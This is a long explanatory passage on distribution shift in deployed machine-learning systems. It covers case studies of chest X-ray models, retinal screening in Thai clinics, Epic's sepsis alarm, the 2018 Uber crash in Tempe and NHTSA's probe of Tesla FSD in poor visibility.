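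Most of the apparent collapse of Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai model has the same cause. The researchers set the model's threshold to detect 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 48% of its positive results were correct, compared with 1.4% at the NIH. If the model had kept its Mount Sinai specificity at the NIH, still only 2.0% of its positive results there would have been correct.

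Label shift doesn't change the AUC, because the AUC measures how often the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, regardless of how many there are of each. The fall in that model's AUC from 0.802 to 0.717 must therefore have another cause, such as different scanners, patients or labelling.

### Correcting scores and estimating the new rate

If label shift is the only change, a hospital can correct the scores without retraining the model. Write π for the share of patients who were ill in the training data and π′ for the share at the new hospital. As for the coughing patients in the earlier clinic example, the odds that a patient with image X is ill are

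odds = [P(X|ill) / P(X|healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Label shift leaves the first bracket unchanged, so the hospital only has to replace the old rate in the second bracket with the new one:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4. If the rate falls from 30% to 3%, the new odds are

4 × (3/97) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 0.29

which is a probability of 0.29/1.29, or about 0.22. The correction assumes that 80% of the patients with a score of 0.80 really were ill under the old rate. It multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it never changes which patient ranks higher.

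The hospital may not know its new rate, but it can estimate it from unlabelled cases. With the test above, the share of patients who test positive is

q = 0.9π′ + 0.1(1 − π′)

Solving for the rate gives

π′ = (q − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

If 12.4% of patients test positive, π′ is 0.024/0.8, or 3%. The estimate is rough in small samples. With 1,000 patients, chance could put it between about 0.4% and 5.6%.

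Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this method to any number of diagnoses and prove that its estimates approach the true rates as the data grow. The model can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its table of right and wrong answers is invertible. With two possible answers, this means ill and healthy patients must test positive at different rates. An older method (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the model's scores. It corrects each score using a guess at the new rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

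### Why a shortcut breaks the correction

Both methods assume that healthy patients' images look the same to the model at the old and new hospitals. A model that relies on a shortcut can violate this assumption even if the disease looks the same at both.

Suppose a model has learned to treat portable scans as a sign of pneumonia, and the new hospital uses portable scanners for many more of its healthy patients. The share of healthy patients who test positive rises from 10% to 30%. If 3% of patients are ill, then 27 ill and 291 healthy patients out of every 1,000 test positive, or 31.8% in total. From this, the formula estimates that 27% of patients are ill.

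That is close to the old rate of 30%, so the correction would barely change the scores. A score of 0.80 would become 0.78, although only 8.5% of the positive results are right. As with the clinic in pollen season, no one can detect the mistake from unlabelled cases, so someone has to check the diagnoses of a sample of patients.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A model can also reject an input it detects as unsuitable. Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, did this in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system could produce a result in under 10 minutes and had been more than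 90% accurate in laboratory tests.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39%.

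The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain standard. Nurses often worked in poor light and had to photograph dozens of patients an hour. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blurred or dark areas could hide parts of the eye that the system needed for a definite result.

At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily miss work or had no car. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye and that the trip was unnecessary. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) points out that retaking photographs also lengthened visits at already overburdened clinics. To spare patients the possible travel and expense, some nurses discouraged them from joining the study, according to NZ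 Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

The change in image quality was covariate shift, because a darker photograph of the same eye has the same correct diagnosis. The refusals were a reasonable response, and probably safer than guessing. Slow connections would have caused delays even with perfect photographs, since each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

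Google could have predicted the refusals by running the system on a few weeks of ordinary photographs from these clinics. An earlier Thai test would not have helped, because *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) used only images that were good enough to grade. Okolo argues that studying the clinics' routines before deployment would have prevented the failures. That is probably true of the refusals, but the field study was also meant to find such problems, and its patients were under medical supervision.

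Beede's team addressed the problem without a new model by changing the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images, along with the patient's records, before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports how a deep learning system performed on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. It detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images.

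Poor photographs are a problem in America as well as Thailand. MDedge reports a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics used a trained photographer, while primary care used medical assistants.

### Larger datasets and newer models

More training data does not reliably remove shortcuts from chest X-ray models, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which adds that the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network. Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests why. If developers add ten more hospitals, each with its own disease rate and image style, the network has ten more styles from which it can guess the rate. Equalising the rates between hospitals would stop image style from helping the network predict disease, but it requires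 discarding images or weighting them unequally.

Training on more varied data can still help. Zech and colleagues' highest score at Indiana came from the model trained on both of the other hospitals, despite its shortcut. Results for chest X-rays remain uneven, though. The commercial pneumonia model had an excellent AUC of 0.923 in emergency patients, but the AUC of a COVID-19 model in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second, partly later set of patients from the same institution.

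We have less evidence about how general-purpose medical models perform when moved to new hospitals. Google Research reports that AMIE, which combines medical histories, laboratory results and images, can interpret complex cases. Its trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is about taking patients' histories before a visit, so it will not measure how well AMIE reads X-rays from different scanners.

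Specialised models have done better in clinics. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that Google's breast cancer system detected more cancers than the first human reader in two studies, with no statistically significant loss of specificity. Google reports that its retinal model has supported more than 600,000 screenings.

The largest independent comparisons are in eye screening, and Retinal Physician summarises two of them. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven systems on 311,604 images from American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Rudnicka and colleagues (2025) tested eight systems, all approved for sale in Europe, on 201,438 screening visits in London and found sensitivities from 84% to 99% for disease that needed referral. The two studies used different patients and standards, so the higher sensitivities in London are only weak evidence of progress.

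In London, each system's results usually varied by less than 2% between groups of different age, sex or ethnicity. The systems differed much more from each other, with false alarm rates among patients with no visible disease ranging from 4.3% to 61.4%. All eight were tested on the same patients, so the gap must come from how their makers trained them and set their thresholds. If England used such a system to decide which images needed a human grader, the best one would remove 77% of visits from the graders' workload and the worst 26%.

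## The Epic sepsis alarm before and during the COVID-19 pandemic

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, and it damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it, according to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's hospital system. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other conditions.

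More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which includes a model meant to warn staff of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the model's alerts, and a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later presented the case as an example of distribution shift. The data had shifted, but the model had also worked badly before the pandemic, largely for other reasons.

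### How the model scores a patient

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression. It converts a weighted sum of its inputs, z, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training also penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting. The inputs include the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Every 15 or 20 minutes the software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if it reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

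Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Malcom reports that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Epic dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

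### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted it if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours, two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. Their figures imply the following:

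| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Most of the 843 correct warnings would have added little, because only 183 of the patients they flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

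According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases, over two thirds of them.

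### Different patients or a different definition

Ordinary distribution shift may explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Michigan's hospital is a referral centre with many complicated cases. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

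The two groups also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another study of the same model used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. This suggests the model did roughly what Epic had trained it to do.

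Epic had trained the model to predict which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis, but Michigan wanted to know which patients were developing it. Such a difference in definition formally counts as concept shift even if nothing about the patients changes, as with the pneumonia labels at Mount Sinai.

### Inputs that recorded doctors' suspicions

The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them raised the patient's score. The software could then alert the doctor to sepsis that he or she already suspected.

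Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in the stay. The earliest point was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may show that a clinician suspects sepsis.

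| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of 0 minutes at two emergency departments in Houston.

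Some of the drop occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that left out clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded its scores from after the first order. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the lack of early data might explain about three fifths of that drop and reliance on orders the rest.

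Neither problem is distribution shift, because the model would presumably have had both at the three health systems that supplied its training data, even if nothing there had changed. The table also shows that changing which scores are counted can move the AUC by 0.25 for the same patients. The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was only 0.13 to 0.20, so differences between the patients may have contributed to it but aren't needed to explain it.

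### The alerts of spring 2020

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter about the case, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame a change in the patients, which they say "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts. The letter gives no figures for the alarm's accuracy before or after the change.

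*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
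| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancellations alone can't increase the number of alerts. If they had removed only patients who never triggered one, the remaining 6,634 patients would have had 953 alerts a day, a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than usual.

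In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10%, so a hospital that tracked this share could have noticed the rise within about two weeks. But the hospital would not have known whether the extra alerts were wrong, which the 24-hospital study did not measure either.

### What kind of shift a new disease causes

Symptoms of bacterial sepsis become weaker evidence of it when a new disease causes similar symptoms. Suppose that 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have bacterial sepsis, and that fever occurs in 60% of them (42 patients) and in 10% of the other 930 (93 patients). Then 42 of the 135 patients with a fever, or 31%, have bacterial sepsis.

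Now 200 COVID-19 patients, 70% of them with a fever, replace 200 patients without sepsis. The hospital still has 42 feverish patients with bacterial sepsis, along with 140 who have COVID-19 and 73 who have neither. The probability that a feverish patient has bacterial sepsis falls to 42/255, or 16%. An alarm triggered by fever would go off nearly twice as often, and each alert would be about half as likely to be right.

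This is concept shift, not label shift, because 7% of patients have bacterial sepsis both before and during the pandemic. The share of patients without bacterial sepsis who had a fever rose from 10% to 23%, much as pollen gave healthy patients a cough in the earlier clinic example. A COVID-19 test among the inputs could have separated the two groups of feverish patients, but the model could not have learned what a positive result meant from data from 2013 to 2015.

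The answer also depends on whether the definition of sepsis includes organ failure caused by COVID-19. If half of the 140 feverish COVID-19 patients developed sepsis in this broader sense, the probability of sepsis given a fever would be 112/255, or 44%, which is higher than before the pandemic. Sepsis-related hospital stays in the US rose faster once COVID-19 appeared, reaching 2.5 million in 2021, according to AONL's *AHRQ report reveals sepsis burden on hospitals during pandemic*. The extra alerts may therefore have been more accurate for sepsis in general, though less accurate for bacterial sepsis.

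Kamran and colleagues cite a finding that the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The pandemic explains why nurses suddenly had too many alerts, but not why 88% of the patients the model flagged at Michigan a year earlier did not have sepsis.

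### The second version

Michigan later turned the alerts back on, and the original model was still triggering them when the hospital switched to a new version in November 2024. Epic began work on that version in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients, which should reduce the effect of differences between hospitals.

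Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually take a culture order and antibiotics as evidence that doctors suspected an infection, so this label still depends on what doctors do and excludes any patient whom nobody treats for one.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Each system had tuned the new version to its own patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

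| Version 2 | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

The original version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and 7% to 14% of those it flagged had sepsis. The new version still had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. But the thresholds show that the same score meant different things at different hospitals, even after local tuning.

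Alerts could have made the new version look better than it was. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case. The researchers think a large effect is unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing staff the scores. They judged the same 198,494 visits by three definitions:

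| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Medicare's hospital quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The broadest definition yields more than twice as many cases as the strictest for the same patients. The AUCs look high partly because 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 across all visits when the team counted only scores from before the first lactate order, but using blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff caused no similar drop.

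The least favourable results come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals without local tuning. Using each patient's highest score, the team found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. This method gave patients without sepsis less time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis. When the team tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because early false alerts suppressed later ones.

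It is still uncertain whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts from the original version began. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because staff who had become more alert to sepsis recorded more mild cases. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

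## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but neither the software nor the employee made an emergency stop.

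As with the sepsis alarm, the main weaknesses existed before the unusual case occurred. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The car had enough time to stop, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

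### How the software predicted movement

The car had a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as well as radars and cameras. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software used their data:

1. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.
2. It gave the object a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, this was usually to continue along the lane.
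3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict its path.
4. If that path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or direction.

The software assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It assigned goals to pedestrians only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still extrapolate from a pedestrian's movement to predict that the person would cross, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

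Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history, as if the object had only just appeared.

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
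| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at about 45 mph for most of this time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right, but she kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later this manoeuvre was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use.

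Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, which it called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded to prompt this. Uber added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently.

After that second, the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

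### From unstable labels to a wrong prediction

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Nearly every time the software changed its label for her, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The software did not place her in the car's path until she was already in it.

Her earlier positions would have given a better forecast. By the NTSB's measurements, she was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and about 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, as she entered the left lane, so she was moving at about 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in another 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived, which is almost exactly what happened.

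At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet away. By a rough calculation, it needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits on braking, so it could have started braking as late as 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) attributes the crash to a wrongly predicted trajectory, which it traces to the tracking history lost when the labels changed. The timeline suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The software labeled Herzberg a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. She moved about 6 feet sideways in those 1.1 seconds, yet the software kept predicting that she would follow the lane. So even with a stable label, the software could predict the wrong path if it assumed the wrong goal.

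Unstable labels also appeared in a later crash. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for over half a minute, but lost track 2.0 seconds before the impact and then labeled the pedestrian correctly only some of the time. These failures probably mattered less than in Tempe, because the pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before impact.

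### A category missing from the design

The earlier example of covariate shift was a pedestrian detector that performed poorly at night. That detector could still output the correct label, "pedestrian", and training it on more night images should improve it.

The problem is different when the model has no label for the right answer. If 2% of road users belong to a missing category, the model will mislabel at least that 2%, however accurate it is on the rest. Reweighting the old examples cannot help because none of them carries the missing label, so someone has to add the category.

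*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls the arrival of new categories semantic shift and holds that a model should make no prediction for them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that has never encountered a bicycle and should flag it as unknown. Usage of the term "distribution shift" varies, as it does for label shift. New categories count under the broader definition, any change in P(X,Y), but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) applies "distributional shift" only where the set of labels stays the same, which would exclude them.

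The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. A person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, which the software had a label for, so the wrong labels were errors on an unusual example of a known category. The real gap was in the list of goals the software could give a pedestrian, which included crossing at a crosswalk but not crossing anywhere else. Training the software on more pictures of pedestrians might have produced the right label, but it would not have added the missing goal. Uber's engineers added it after the crash, and also made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed.

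It is less clear why the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of the design, in which the software could label pedestrians anywhere but gave them a goal only near crosswalks. A simpler explanation may be that she was pushing a bicycle, which was side-on to the car. The automation file does not describe Uber's training data, so we cannot tell from the file whether the data included few examples of people pushing bicycles.

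### Whether anything had shifted

The road had not changed in any important way. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for such crossings with motorised dummies on a closed course. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, beside signs telling people not to cross.

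The crash also took place within Uber's operational design domain, which allowed testing at up to 45 mph on city streets, by day or night, in anything but heavy rain or snow. Like the rare European road sign that Hodge and colleagues describe, Herzberg's crossing was a situation inside the domain that the software could not handle. Darkness is unlikely to explain much, because lidar and radar do not depend on daylight.

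If this was distribution shift, it was present from the first test drive, because Uber had designed the software for roads where people cross only at crosswalks. The software would probably have had the same difficulty with Herzberg a year earlier.

However, the safeguards around the software had changed. Uber used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person. According to Fortune (2019), Cruise and other companies used two people per car.

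### Brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo's built-in emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, they solved both problems so that the two systems could run together.

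The NTSB made several estimates of what might have happened under different circumstances. The last row of this table is a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures.

| Single change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
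| The car runs Uber's software from September 2018 | Braking starts more than 4 seconds before impact, and there is no collision |
| Uber's software brakes without the one-second delay | An impact at a little over 30 mph |

Removing the delay would have helped least, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase. The useful time had already passed while the software was predicting the wrong path.

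Volvo assumed in its simulation that the car's sensors worked perfectly. It had also designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. Uber's simulation is weaker evidence about any single fix because the new software included other changes.

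### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the driving environment and the software "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 5 of the last 6 seconds before impact. When police later recreated the scene at the same hour, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle, dressed like the pedestrian, from 637 feet away.

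The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It added Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. It did not include the system's wrong labels and predictions in the probable cause or the contributing factors, but in a separate finding it criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk they posed.

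The most important failure was in predicting where Herzberg would go, and much of that failure came from rules that Uber's engineers had written. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a blog post about the agency's preliminary findings, instead says the main problem was a failure of Uber's perception system. That system did mislabel Herzberg, but the sensors detected her in time, and the software kept tracking her until the crash.

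There is a good argument for looking beyond the software, because it was experimental and everyone expected it to make mistakes. Uber relied on the operator to catch them. But naming her inattention as the probable cause understates Uber's part in the crash. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, as decades of research cited by the NTSB show, and the operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked her recordings before the crash. The company knew that operators used their phones because it had caught 18 of them doing so in the previous year.

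Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, emphasised Uber's role more than the formal wording does. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he describes the actions of the software and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem". Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family, according to *What's my role?* (2024).

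*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses the crash to argue that automated cars should detect unfamiliar inputs and then fall back on cautious behaviour. The software in the Tempe car labelled Herzberg as an unknown object several times, but instead of responding cautiously, it treated her as stationary each time.

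## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads while the driver watches and remains responsible. It follows the road using only cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras and FSD may not have warned the driver in time. So far, NHTSA has not found a defect.

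The Uber car in Tempe had good sensor data and made wrong predictions from it. In fog the data itself gets worse, so a safe system also has to detect when its input is unreliable.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

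On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency also plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

In 2024, NHTSA suspected that FSD failed to react properly to poor visibility. It now suspects a more specific failure in the degradation detection system, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

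Tesla has since updated the degradation detection system. According to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The sample is also very small. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update might have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Tesla started work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. If engineers designed the update with that crash in mind, the nine cases are not a fully independent test.

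### The move from radar to cameras

A radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching. Fog and low sun barely affect it, but its picture is coarse, and a metal sign or a bridge can look like a stopped car. A camera gives far more detail but needs light and contrast.

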